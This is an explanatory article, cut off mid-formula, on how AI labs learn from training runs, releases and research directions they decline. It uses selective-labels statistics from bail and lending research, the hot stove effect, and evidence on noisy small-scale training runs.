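# Learning from the AI training runs, model releases and research directions that labs decided against

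## What AI labs decline and which outcomes go missing

AI labs, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build large artificial-intelligence models. A declined option is a training run, model release or research direction that a lab seriously considered and then rejected, stopped or shelved. After a lab releases a model, it can see how many people want it, what they use it for and whether it misbehaves. When it declines an option, it mostly has to guess at the counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened had it gone ahead. Those guesses shape the lab's later decisions and the safety norms that labs share.

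### Training runs, releases and research directions

A training run is the computation that produces a model. Software feeds data through a neural network and adjusts the network's internal numbers in a great many small steps to reduce its errors. In pre-training, usually the first stage, a language model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes later, the model attempts tasks and the software strengthens whatever behaviour scored well. Large runs tie up a lot of equipment. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI development, estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 specialised chips for 90 to 165 days.

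A release makes a finished model available outside the lab. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats this external deployment as a separate stage from research and internal deployment. A lab can therefore decline to release a model that its own staff already use.

A research direction is a line of work, such as developing a new network design or a new way of training models to follow instructions. Labs can drop one by moving people and chips to other work, sometimes without a formal decision, so dropped directions are the hardest declined options to spot from outside the lab.

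Labs can also decline an option to different degrees. A lab may never start it, as with the large reinforcement-learning run that OpenAI was still keeping on hold in August 2026, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It may stop partway because early results disappoint. It may delay a release. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had held back its GPT-6 Astra model for "a certain number of weeks" after a security incident. A lab may also restrict a release, as OpenAI then did with the same model because of concern about hacking. Such restrictions have become fairly common, and Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) describes both OpenAI and Anthropic as releasing models to select partners first. Finally, a lab may shelve an option indefinitely.

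These degrees determine how much of the outcome anyone sees. A delayed release does have an outcome, but the lab has usually changed its safeguards by then, so it is weak evidence of what an earlier release would have done. A restricted release produces real use by a chosen group, who may be more careful or more expert than the general public. A shelved model gets no outside use. In practice, the boundaries are unclear. When OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) described a model the company would not release, while *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) described a postponement.

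### What a declined option leaves behind

Labs have some data on most of the options they decline, even though they never saw the outcome. A lab that stops a training run partway still has the loss curve, which plots the model's error as training proceeds. A lab that shelves a model still has the model file and has usually tested it. The lab lacks the result of the step it didn't take, such as finishing the run or releasing the model.

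| Declined option | What the lab normally still has | What never happened |
|---|---|---|
| Training run, never started | Results of smaller runs; forecasts | The full-size run |
| Training run, stopped partway | Loss curve and saved copies of the model up to the stop | The rest of the curve; the finished model's abilities and faults |
| Finished model, not released | Test results; the experience of staff who used it | Use by the outside world |
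| Research direction, dropped | Early experiments and the arguments around them | Whatever further work would have found |

The surviving material is only indirect evidence of what would have happened if the lab had gone ahead, and some of it is better evidence than the rest. Even a full set of test scores for a shelved model, the most tempting evidence to rely on, leaves open how the model would have behaved in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of an unreleased model exposed failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed.

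Outcomes go missing in different ways, and the possible remedy depends on how. An **unrealised outcome** never occurred because the lab declined the option, so no record of it can exist. For example, OpenAI indefinitely halted its plan for a sexually explicit version of ChatGPT in March 2026, according to Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026), which summarises a Financial Times report. The company said hard data were lacking on how intimate chats with AI affect users and society, and that it wanted long-term research on the subject. Such research may yield a decent estimate of those effects, but it cannot show what ChatGPT's users would have done with that product that spring.

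An **unrecorded outcome** is one that somebody noticed but nobody wrote down in usable form. Suppose an engineer watches a small training run become unstable, mentions it in a meeting and changes jobs the next year. A team that later tries the same method won't know about the instability. Unrecorded outcomes are probably common. Chappidi and Singh (2026), in *To Build or Not to Build?*, a study of why organisations give up on AI systems, note that abandoned projects often get less formal documentation than others.

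An **unshared outcome** is one that a lab has recorded but not shared outside the lab. An internal report that a training method fails at large scale doesn't help a rival that is about to spend millions on the same method. The failures that OpenAI saw in internal use were unshared outcomes until the company published its account of them.

A single decision can involve all of these. Suppose a lab shelves a chatbot. Its test scores sit in an internal database, two testers had misgivings they never wrote down, and the public never used it. A registry of declined decisions, a structured record that the lab opens before it decides and follows up afterwards, could preserve the misgivings and make the scores available to others, but even a good registry could not show how the public would have reacted.

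### How much work never reaches a released model

Nobody outside the labs has counted the options they decline, so the nearest available measure of scale is spending. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares three companies' total R&D compute spending with the amount spent on final training runs, the runs that directly produced released models. Final runs made up 9.6% of OpenAI's spending in 2024, or roughly $500 million out of $5 billion. At two much smaller Chinese companies, over twelve-month periods ending in 2025, they made up 22.6% of $141 million (MiniMax) and 12.3% of $216 million (Z.ai).

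The other 90% of OpenAI's spending includes small-scale experiments that informed the final runs, the generation of synthetic training data, and basic research, much of which presumably succeeded. It also includes failed ideas and models that OpenAI trained but never released, and the available figures don't separate these from the rest. The 90% is best read as an upper limit on what OpenAI spent on declined work that had got far enough to use computing time. Options that the company rejected on paper cost almost nothing and don't appear in the figures.

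The estimates themselves are rough. MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their research computing costs when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange. OpenAI's total comes from press reports about documents for investors, which gave $3 billion for training and a further $1 billion for research as one year's share of a cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and so counted $2 billion. For most models the cost of the final run comes from a conversion:

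$$\text{cost} = \frac{\text{operations}}{\text{peak chip speed} \times \text{utilisation} \times 3600} \times \text{price per chip-hour}$$

Here "operations" is the number of arithmetic steps in the run, peak speed is in operations per second, and utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chips achieve. For MiniMax and Z.ai, Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation of 15% to 35% in pre-training and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. Across those two ranges alone, the estimated cost of the same run varies nearly fivefold. Uncertainty about one model can also change a company's whole figure. Excluding the Hailuo video models lowers MiniMax's share from 22.6% to 12.2%, with a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%. These are shares of spending. Chips sit idle more often during experiments than during a final run, so final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic than of the spending.

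None of this changes the finding that final runs took a minority of the money at all three companies. But the OpenAI figure is from 2024, and the split may have changed as the company's computing grew. Epoch AI put OpenAI's research-and-development computing at a projected $9 billion for 2025, and reports that the company has since committed to about $50 billion of computing for all purposes in 2026.

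Denain and Wu also looked for signs that companies learn from each other's experiments. A company behind the frontier can pick up what works from publications, rumours or a leader's released models, and should need fewer experiments of its own. MiniMax's higher share fits that prediction and Z.ai's does not, but three companies are too few to settle the question. Even if companies do learn this way, a rival can learn far more from a released model about what its maker kept than about what it tried and dropped.

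### Why organisations abandon AI systems

Spending data don't show why AI systems are abandoned. The best source on the reasons is Chappidi and Singh's study, although it covers AI systems of every kind and includes little about the large labs. They first reviewed about 160 academic papers, news reports and industry documents and sorted the reasons for abandoning a system into six categories. They then applied the categories to two sets of real cases.

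The first set came from the AIAAIC Repository, a public database where volunteers report AI incidents and controversies. Of its 2,109 entries in October 2025, 143 contained a word such as "suspension" or "scrapped" in the field for the organisation's response. Chappidi and Singh kept 91 of these and excluded 52, for instance because the organisation had only updated the system or later brought it back. For the second set, they surveyed practitioners. After exclusions, 28 people described 12 systems their organisations had abandoned and 5 that had gone ahead although the respondent thought they should have been dropped.

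| Reason for abandonment | Example | Incident cases (of 91) | Survey cases (of 17) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | Discrimination, loss of privacy | 81 | 3 |
| Stakeholder feedback | Public backlash, objections from staff | 45 or 48 | 8 |
| Legal and regulatory concerns | Data-protection law | 37 or 38 | 1 |
| Development challenges | Poor data, weak performance | 23 or 26 | 14 |
| Organisational dynamics | Changed priorities, no senior sponsor | 3 or 10 | 9 |
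| Resource constraints | Cost, shortage of computing power | 4 | 9 |

A case can have several reasons, so the columns add up to more than the number of cases. Where the table gives two numbers, the paper's text and its summary table differ.

The two columns describe largely different kinds of cases. A system normally enters an incident database because it upset somebody, which usually requires it to be in use. Of the 91 systems, 77 (85%) were already deployed when their owners gave them up. Volunteers working from press coverage can learn about discrimination complaints and lawsuits, but rarely about the budget meetings that practitioners see. Only one of the 12 abandoned systems in the survey had been deployed, and respondents mostly blamed bad data, unclear measures of success, shifting priorities and cost. The survey also let them choose any number of reasons from a prepared list, which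 would tend to bring out mundane factors that news stories omit.

Public explanations also distort the record. Critics of Alpaca, a language model that Stanford University took offline, had complained about misinformation, but in the public statement that Chappidi and Singh cite, Stanford's spokesperson gave only the cost of maintaining it as a factor. An outsider classifying the case has to decide whether to believe one account or both.

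The 85% mostly reflects how cases get into the database, so it does not show when organisations usually abandon AI systems. Those 77 systems do not count as declined options here either, because organisations approved them and reversed the decision after people had used them and the results were visible. That leaves 14 of the 2,109 entries as the public record of AI systems given up before full deployment, and some of those 14 had reached a pilot.

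The survey gets closer to the missing cases, but it is very small. Chappidi and Singh recruited through LinkedIn, Slack, mailing lists and workshops, so respondents were self-selected. The 5 systems that "should have been" abandoned were judged so by people whose view had not prevailed. In the only case that resembles a decision at an AI lab, an organisation tried to build its own large language model to compete with industry and gave up at the evaluation stage. The respondent cited too little data, weak performance, high cost, worries about computing power, and the ease of buying a model from someone else. This single case can't support a claim about how OpenAI or Anthropic make such decisions.

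Two findings seem likely to carry over, if only because they concern ordinary habits of organisations. Most respondents reported no set process for deciding whether to build or abandon a system. Many also expected their organisation to return to the abandoned project if it had "more time" or "better employee bandwidth", and someone would then need to know why the work stopped.

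## One-sided feedback: what accepted cases can and cannot show about rejected ones

Courts and banks, like AI labs, see outcomes only for the options they take. A judge who denies bail never learns whether the defendant would have come back to court, and a bank that refuses a loan never learns whether the applicant would have repaid it. Courts and banks make thousands of fairly similar decisions a year, so much of the research on one-sided feedback uses their records. Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues (2017) describe the difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem*, whose title is the name researchers now use for it. A label is the recorded outcome from which a prediction model learns, and past decisions determine which cases get one. D’Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* that the data available for judging a new way of deciding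 come from the old one.

### Why released models are a poor guide to declined ones

Four symbols are enough to state the problem. Applied to a lab's release decisions, and loosely following Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, they are:

- $D$, the decision: 1 if the lab releases the model, 0 if it declines.
- $X$, the visible features: whatever is in the record, such as test scores.
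- $U$, private information that influenced the decision but isn't in the record, such as a tester's unease after a long session with the model.
- $Y$, the outcome: 1 if release leads to serious harm, 0 if it doesn't. The lab sees $Y$ only when $D = 1$.

The harm rate the lab would have seen had it released everything is

$$P(Y{=}1) = P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}1)\,P(D{=}1) + P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}0)\,P(D{=}0)$$

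The lab knows every term on the right except $P(Y{=}1 \mid D{=}0)$, the harm rate among declined models. The rate among released models would be a good substitute if the decision had nothing to do with harm, but the lab was trying to decline the harmful ones. If it has any skill at this, the harm rate is higher among declined models than among released ones. If it mostly declines models for cost or fear of bad press, the rate could be lower. More data of the same kind won't help, because the average among accepted cases converges to the wrong number, as Chen and colleagues note.

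Adjusting for $X$ can repair this. The analyst groups cases with similar visible features, then applies the harm rate among each group's accepted cases to its rejected ones. This works under two conditions. First, within each group, the private information $U$ must either have played no part in the decision or have no bearing on harm. Second, decision-makers must have accepted some cases in every group, a condition called overlap.

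De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018) argue in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* that overlap usually fails in this setting even when $U$ doesn't matter. Experts reject the clearest cases every time, so those cases never get an outcome. In New Hampshire, for example, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for bail, and no amount of data on released defendants would show how such people behave on release.

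### Twenty models, four of them declined

Suppose a lab considered releasing 20 finished models. It released 16, of which 2 caused serious harm, and held back 4. The harm rate among released models is 2 in 16, or 12.5%. Had the lab released all 20, the rate would have been 10% if none of the 4 caused serious harm (2 in 20) and 30% if all of them did (6 in 20). The lab can't narrow that range using the record of the 16 without assuming something about the 4.

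The example can also include one visible feature, each model's score on a test of hacking ability. Six models scored high. The lab released 4 of them, and 2 of those caused harm. The other 14 scored low, and the lab released 12 of them, none of which caused harm. The 4 declined models are therefore 2 high scorers and 2 low scorers. Adjusting for the test score, we would expect half of the declined high scorers and none of the declined low scorers to cause harm. That adds 1 harmful model, for an overall rate of 3 in 20, or 15%.

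That estimate depends on both conditions. Perhaps the lab declined those 2 high scorers because testers had watched them plan a convincing attack, but nobody recorded this. In that case both might well have caused harm, which would make the rate 20%. If instead the lab had a firm rule against releasing high scorers, it would have no released high scorers to compare with and couldn't make the adjustment. This second problem is likely to be common at AI labs, since a new model is often more capable than anything the lab has released.

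The missing outcomes affect some error rates but not others. The table counts a declined model as a mistaken rejection if it would have caused no serious harm. This is a simplification, because a harmless model can still be unsuccessful.

| Question about the 20 decisions | Answer |
|---|---|
| What share of released models caused harm? | 12.5% (2 of 16) |
| What share of all decisions were mistaken approvals? | 10% (2 of 20) |
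| What share of declined models were mistaken rejections? | Anywhere from 0% to 100% |
| What share of harmful models did the lab stop? | 0% to 67% (0 of 2, up to 4 of 6) |
| What share of harmless models did the lab decline? | 0% to 22% (0 of 14, up to 4 of 18) |
| What share of decisions were right? | 70% to 90% (14 to 18 of 20) |

The lab can count its mistaken approvals if somebody notices the harm and traces it to the model, but it can't work out what share of dangerous models its safety process stops, which is arguably the figure it most needs.

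The lab can use its own record to test a stricter rule but not a looser one. If it had declined every high scorer, it would have avoided both harmful releases and lost 2 harmless ones, which it can work out from outcomes it saw. It has no comparable way to work out what would have happened if it had released the other 4.

Even the known figures are uncertain because there are so few models. If the 16 releases were independent draws from one large pool of similar models, 2 harmful ones would give a standard 95% interval of about 2% to 38% for the true harm rate. The models aren't similar, so the real uncertainty is presumably larger.

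### Survivorship bias and publication bias

Two better-known problems also leave an analyst with a partial sample, but in both the missing outcome happened. One is survivorship bias, which comes from studying only the cases that lasted. Suppose the lab withdraws its 2 harmful models, and a year later an analyst surveys the 14 models still on the market and finds no serious harm. The analyst could correct the mistake by checking old incident reports, which would show the harm the withdrawn models caused.

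Publication bias comes from studying only published results. Suppose the lab ran the same safety test on all 20 models, 13 passed, and it published only those 13 results. A reader would see a 100% pass rate when the true rate was 65%. The lab still has the other 7 results and could release them.

One-sided feedback is different because the 4 declined models were never released, so no file could record whether releasing them would have caused harm. The problems can also occur together. An outsider may not know that the 4 declined models exist, and then can't calculate even the range from 10% to 30%, which depends on how many models the lab declined. A registry could supply that number.

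### Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers

Researchers have several ways of estimating unobserved outcomes but have not agreed on which is best. In *Confronting Label Indeterminacy in Automated Bail Decisions* (May 2026), Steging and Zbiegień compared five ways to treat denied-bail cases in Pennsylvania court data and asked which would be legally legitimate.

The best-known approach uses courts that assign cases to judges more or less at random, where some judges are more lenient than others. A defendant whom a strict judge jailed might have gone free under a lenient one. The lenient judge's record therefore includes outcomes for the kind of defendant whose outcomes are missing from the strict judge's record.

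Suppose two judges each see 100 randomly assigned defendants. The lenient judge releases 90, and 18 of them commit a crime before trial. The strict judge releases 80, and 12 do. If the lenient judge would also have released everyone the strict judge released, the 10 extra releases account for the 6 extra offenders. So about 60% of these borderline defendants offend, compared with 15% of the people the strict judge releases. About 4 in 10 of the strict judge's borderline refusals were therefore mistaken, which no one could learn from the strict judge's files alone.

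Lakkaraju and colleagues built a method called contraction on this idea, to compare human judges with a prediction model. It starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are all known. The prediction model ranks them by risk, and the researchers remove the 10 riskiest, which leaves 80, the same number the strict judge released. If fewer than 12 of those 80 offended, the model did better than the strict judge at the same level of leniency. Contraction only removes people from a set of releases, so it never requires an unobserved outcome. For the same reason, it can't evaluate a rule more lenient than the most lenient judge.

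*Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2018) simulates bail decisions that follow an algorithm's risk ranking. In the simulation, crime falls by up to 24.7% with no change in the share of defendants jailed, or jailing falls by up to 41.9% with no increase in crime. Both figures depend on estimates of what jailed defendants would have done if released, because the algorithm would have freed some of them. The random assignment of judges makes those estimates much more credible than a simple adjustment for $X$ would.

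Judges might say they know things about a defendant that the data leave out. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023), in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, tested this on cases where bail judges overrode an algorithm's recommendation, and found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A few judges apparently do have useful private information, but $U$ can also be noise or prejudice. Correcting for the missing outcomes can also improve accuracy. Arnold, Dobbie and Hull (2025), in *Building Nondiscriminatory Algorithms in Selected Data*, made this correction using the near-random assignment of New York City's bail judges, and their algorithms predicted misconduct better as a result.

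Chen and colleagues spell out what has to be true for the comparison of decision-makers to work:

1. Decision-makers differ in how readily they accept similar cases.
2. Who gets which case is unrelated to the private information and to the outcome, once the analyst accounts for $X$.
3. The decision-maker affects the recorded outcome only by accepting or rejecting.

Even then, getting an exact rate for the whole population requires the further assumption that a defendant's hidden risk is unrelated to how much the choice of judge matters for that defendant. Chen and colleagues consider this too strong, and it fails for the invented judges. Dividing the difference in crimes by the difference in releases, $(0.18 - 0.12)/(0.90 - 0.80)$, gives a rate of 60% for all defendants. But the true rate can be at most 28%, because the lenient judge's cases include 18 known offenders and only 10 people who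 were jailed. The formula overestimates the rate because the choice of judge matters most for borderline defendants, who are riskier than average. When the assumption fails, Chen and colleagues use a range instead, which here is 18% to 28%.

AI labs meet the first condition, since some are stricter than others, but not the other two. The second fails because each lab judges the models it built, not models assigned to it at random, so a difference in outcomes could come from the models as easily as from the labs' strictness. The third fails because the lab that releases a model also chooses its safeguards, price and customers, all of which affect how much harm follows. A rival's release of a similar model is still of some use as proxy evidence, but it is weaker evidence than the bail comparison. Comparing a lab with its own past is no better, because its standards and its models change together.

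### Using agreement among experts

Comparing judges also fails for cases that every judge rejects. For these, De-Arteaga and colleagues suggested trusting the experts. Their data came from a child-welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which received 83,311 referrals concerning 47,305 children between 2010 and 2014. A call worker decides whether a report deserves investigation. The data show whether authorities moved the child out of the home within the next 730 days, but only for reports that the worker chose for investigation.

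The method first trains a model to predict the call workers' decisions, which is possible because every referral has one. Where the predicted chance of an investigation is below 5%, the method assumes practically all call workers would turn the case down and fills in the missing outcome as "no removal". It then gives extra weight to investigated cases of a kind workers rarely investigate, so that these cases stand in for similar ones the workers turned down.

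On the real data this made almost no difference to overall performance, probably because workers were seldom that sure a case could be dropped. De-Arteaga and her co-authors then altered the data so that workers confidently turned down many more cases and were always right to do so. A model trained only on investigated cases predicted poorly on those cases, and filling in the workers' judgement fixed much of this. The exercise therefore shows how much the method helps when the experts are right.

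The method's weak point is its assumption that experts who agree are right. In a follow-up, *Leveraging Expert Consistency to Improve Algorithmic Decision Support*, De-Arteaga, Jeanselme and colleagues (2021) refined the method to check whether an apparent consensus rests on many experts or only one or two. They also warned that experts may agree because they share a false belief or a bias, and that the observed data alone can't rule this out.

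At an AI lab, the people who assess a model read the same test results, work for the same employer and have often discussed the model before they vote, so their agreement may amount to one judgement repeated several times. Applying the method here is also somewhat circular. If a lab fills in "harmful" for each of the 4 models its staff agreed to decline, it gets a harm rate of 30% and a record with no mistaken rejections, because the lab assumed there were none. Expert judgement is more useful if each assessor records a separate forecast before the discussion. The cases where forecasts differ are then the best ones to re-examine.

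### Accepting some cases at random

The most direct remedy is to accept some cases that the usual rule would reject. *Fighting Sampling Bias* (Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues, 2024) describes how a lender builds and tests its credit-scoring model on the applicants it accepted, then uses the model to score everyone who applies. Some lenders therefore approve a small random share of the applicants they would normally turn down. They lose money on many of these loans, but they learn from the repayments how rejected applicants behave, without assuming anything about $U$.

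*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020) works out when this kind of experiment is worth its cost. In Wei's model, applicants are indistinguishable and the lender doesn't know what share would repay. The lender gains $1 - c$ when an accepted applicant repays, loses $c$ when one defaults, and earns nothing from a rejection. With $c = 0.8$, lending breaks even if 80% repay.

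The best policy depends on how much the lender cares about the future. If later earnings count for less than present ones, the lender should accept applicants until its estimate of the repayment rate falls below a cut-off. The cut-off is lenient at first, when each loan teaches the lender a lot, and rises towards $c$ as evidence builds up. Once the lender stops, it gets no new evidence, so an unlucky early run of defaults can shut out a group that would have been profitable. If the lender instead cares only about its average earnings over an endless series of applicants, it should always keep some chance of accepting, because the cost of any one trial loan has no effect on that average, while discovering a mistake can raise it.

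AI labs have far fewer cases than the endless series. Suppose the lab with 20 models had given each of the 4 models it meant to decline a 5% chance of release. The chance that it would have released at least one is about 19%, and it would learn little about the other three from one release. The stakes also differ. A default costs the lender a known sum that it agreed to risk, whereas a dangerous model can hurt people who accepted no such risk, possibly on a scale that no successful release would make up for. It would be indefensible for a lab to release a model it believes is dangerous in order to find out whether it is.

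Random acceptance makes more sense where a lab would lose only money and staff time if the project failed. A lab that turns down hundreds of proposals a year for small training experiments could run a random few of them in isolation and learn how often its reviewers are wrong. It could do the same with harmless product features. Large training runs are too expensive and too rare for this, and they can have safety risks.

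### When decisions change the cases that come next

Decisions also change the cases that arrive later. Loan applicants, for example, learn what a bank looks for and adapt. The remedies so far don't account for this effect, which machine-learning researchers call performative prediction. A standard result is that, under certain conditions, repeatedly retraining a model on the latest data leads to a stable model that suits the population it has helped create. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, showed that this guarantee can fail if the decision-maker retrains only on accepted cases.

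Their proof uses a small example in which everyone would have a good outcome, such as repaying a loan. One person in ten has a feature with the value $+1$, and the rest have $-1$. A lender whose model favours $+1$ accepts only that tenth, sees all of them repay, and retrains its model to favour $+1$ more strongly. Had it seen everyone's outcome, it would have put no weight on the feature. Each retraining pushes the model to the far end of its allowed range, where it is as wrong as it can be. Nobody in the example changes their behaviour, so one-sided feedback alone is enough to cause the failure.

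Valdrighi and colleagues propose assuming nearly the worst about the cases nobody saw. For each rejected case, the decision-maker sets a lower limit $l$ and an upper limit $u$ on the probability of a good outcome, and then picks the model that does best if the truth lies at whichever end is less favourable. For a common type of model, the distance between the result of one such retraining and the result with full information is at most proportional to

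$$\mathbb{E}\big[(1 - D)(u - l)\big]$$

which is the share of cases rejected multiplied by the average width of the limits for those cases. In their simulated lending market, the cautious method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome visible.

This remedy requires the least from an AI lab, since it needs neither random assignment nor risky releases. The 20-model example already used its crudest form. With no knowledge of the declined models, the limits are 0 and 1. A fifth of the models were declined, so the expression is 0.2, the full gap between 10% and 30%. If the lab could justify the claim that each declined model had between a 25% and a 75% chance of causing harm, the expected harm rate across all 20 would lie between 15% and 25%.

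Defending such a claim is the hard part. Valdrighi and colleagues use earlier accepted cases to narrow their limits over time, assuming that the odds for a given type of applicant change only a little from one round to the next. A lender has plenty of earlier applicants of most types, but a lab deciding on its most capable model so far has no earlier cases of that type, and its past releases have also changed the conditions the new model would meet. After a model that is good at hacking comes out, defenders fix the flaws it finds and attackers learn how to use it, so the same model could do more or less damage six months later. A lab would therefore have to base its limits mostly on forecasts and tests made before the decision.

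## Why mistaken rejections last longer than mistaken approvals

Labs rely on how similar options did before to make forecasts, and they collect more results on options that start well. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, showed that this habit alone can produce lasting errors. Suppose a lab tries two equally good training methods, A and B. By luck, A looks worse than it is in its first trial and B looks better. The lab drops A, so nothing corrects its underestimate of A. It keeps using B, and further results soon correct its overestimate of B.

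Denrell and March called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself on a hot stove lid and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They argued that the effect can make an organisation look averse to risk and novelty even if nobody in it dislikes either. *The Hot Stove Effect* (2023), a review chapter, applies the same logic to mistrust: people who distrust others deal with them less, so they seldom find out if their distrust is mistaken.

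The effect concerns how long errors last, not how common they are. When deciding, labs probably overrate the options they pick. If a lab tries ten equally good methods once each and picks the top scorer, the winner's score will on average be about 1.5 standard deviations too high. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, proved that picking an option because it looks good biases its average upwards, as does stopping the trials once results look good, while giving more trials to whatever is doing well biases averages downwards. But the lab will then collect more results on the winner and far fewer on the other nine.

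### Denrell's two-period model

*Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* (Denrell, 2024) gives a small example. An option has a true value of 0, and each trial returns that value plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. A learner runs 2 trials, then 10 more if their average is positive or only 1 more if it is negative, and finally averages all the results. Every trial is unbiased and counts equally, yet the expected final average is −0.141, and 58.7% of learners end with an average below zero.

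This happens because later trials dilute good luck more than bad luck. If the first 2 trials average 1, they total 2. The next 10 add nothing on average, so the expected final average is 2/12, or 1/6. If the first 2 trials average −1, only 1 more follows, and the expected final average is −2/3. Across all learners, the positive first averages have a mean of 0.564 and the negative ones a mean of −0.564. The extra trials shrink these means to 0.094 and −0.376, whose midpoint is −0.141.

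The general formula is

$$E[\bar{x}_2] = -\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}\,(h-l)}{\sqrt{2\pi}\,(k+l)(k+h)}\;e^{-c^2k/2\sigma^2}$$

- $\bar{x}_2$ is the average of all the trials, and $E$ means its expected value.
- $k$ is the number of first-period trials, here 2. With 20 instead, the bias would be only −0.025.
- $h$ and $l$ are the numbers of further trials after a good start (10) and a poor one (1). If they were equal there would be no bias, and if poor starters got more trials the bias would be upwards.
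- $c$ is the cut-off between a good start and a poor one, here 0. The exponential term equals 1 when the cut-off matches the true value. It shrinks as the two move apart, because then nearly all learners fall on the same side and run the same number of trials.
- $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise in one trial.

Noisier trials make the bias larger because they push first averages further from zero in both directions, and the low ones then recover less. With $\sigma = 5$, the expected final average is −0.705, five times as far below zero. The share of learners below zero stays the same, at about 58.5%, because multiplying every result by 5 doesn't change its sign. (Denrell's figures of 58.7% and 58.3% for the two noise levels differ only through simulation error.)

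Labs often abandon an option entirely after a poor start, which corresponds to $l = 0$. With $\sigma = 1$, the formula then gives −0.235, and about 68% of learners end below zero.

Denrell proves that the average is biased downwards for any distribution of results, as long as better early results lead to more trials. *Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (2017) proves a similar result for many standard algorithms that choose repeatedly among options, and *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference* (2026) calculates the size of the bias under such algorithms. The claim that most learners' estimates end up too low assumes a symmetric distribution. When harms are rare but severe, most learners can end up with estimates that are too high, because a short trial usually contains no harm.

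### Learners who allow for thin evidence

Bayesian learners trust an average of 3 trials less than an average of 12, as they should. They start with a prior, an expectation of how good such options tend to be, and move away from it only as far as the evidence justifies. In Denrell's Bayesian version, the learners know that the options' true values vary around 0 with a standard deviation of 1. As before, they run 2 trials and then either 10 more or 1 more.

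The learners' average belief is exactly 0, so they are unbiased on average. If a learner could predict that more data would lower its belief, it should have lowered the belief already. Yet 53.4% of the learners end with a belief below zero, or 57.7% if the variance of the noise is 5 instead of 1. The average is still 0 because the low beliefs rest on fewer trials and are therefore less extreme than the high ones.

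Denrell says most of these learners underestimate their option, but only in the sense that more than half think it is worse than average when only half of the options are. Any one learner's estimate is as likely to be too high as too low. A lab that weighed its evidence this well would end up with a long list of options that it believed, with little confidence, to be slightly poor. It would go wrong if a later team treated those judgments as firm findings.

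### Noise in small training runs

The hot stove effect causes lasting errors at AI labs only if early trials are noisy, poor early results lead to fewer later trials, and nobody else supplies the missing results. Research directions and small training runs fit these conditions best because labs try them repeatedly. Release decisions fit less well because each concerns one model, although a bad experience could lead a lab to avoid a whole type of release.

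Developers commonly choose training data and methods by training small models and scaling up whatever does best, but the small models' scores vary partly by chance. *Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) measured this variation. For models with a billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), scores on one question-answering test varied by 1.7 percentage points across the last 30 copies saved during training. Changing only the random starting values of the parameters or the order of the data also changed the scores.

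*DataDecide* (2025) compares 25 sets of training data. Ranking them by training 150-million-parameter models picked out the better of two datasets for a billion-parameter model about 80% of the time. Small runs are therefore worth doing, but roughly one comparison in five is wrong. Many of these errors are presumably between datasets of similar quality, where the wrong choice does little harm. Labs' own pilot runs may also be larger and more reliable.

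Some errors in small-scale trials are systematic, so repeating the trial would only confirm the mistake. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* reports that some improvements bring little benefit, or even do harm, until a developer applies them at large scale.

When a lab picks the worse of two datasets, it mistakenly approves one and mistakenly rejects the other. It may notice that the large model trained on the chosen dataset falls short of its forecast, but not that the other dataset would have done better. Later results therefore only partly correct a mistaken approval, and only if the lab has something to compare them with, such as a forecast.

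### How one bad result can close a line of research

The most direct evidence that a poor first result leads to fewer later trials comes from automated research. *VHarness-SRSI* (Lin, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop in which an AI agent repeatedly rewrites the code around a fixed model that answers questions about videos. The code controls, for example, how many video frames the model sees. The loop tests each version on validation questions and compares it with the best version so far. The researchers also scored some versions on questions the loop never used, so they could check some of its rejections.

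On one benchmark, the agent built on 77% of the versions that beat the current best and on 8% of the rest. The chance of a follow-up was 69% for a version that won by a single question and 7% for one that lost by a single question. The researchers checked only some of the rejected versions. Of those, 37% did better on the separate questions than the version they had lost to, but the share among the others may differ.

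In one run, a version that used 32 frames lost by 10 questions. The agent wrote in its memory that the frame count was "MINED OUT", and no later version used more than 16. In another run with the same set-up, a version with about 34 frames lost by 12 questions, but a related version with 18 frames won by 10. The agent kept exploring, and its best version used 25 to 30 frames. That version scored 67.3% on the separate questions, compared with 64.8% for the first run.

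Lin and colleagues also calculated how often the loop would permanently lose a good option:

$$P_{\text{lost}} = \Phi\left(\frac{\omega - \Delta}{\sigma}\right)(1 - \rho)$$

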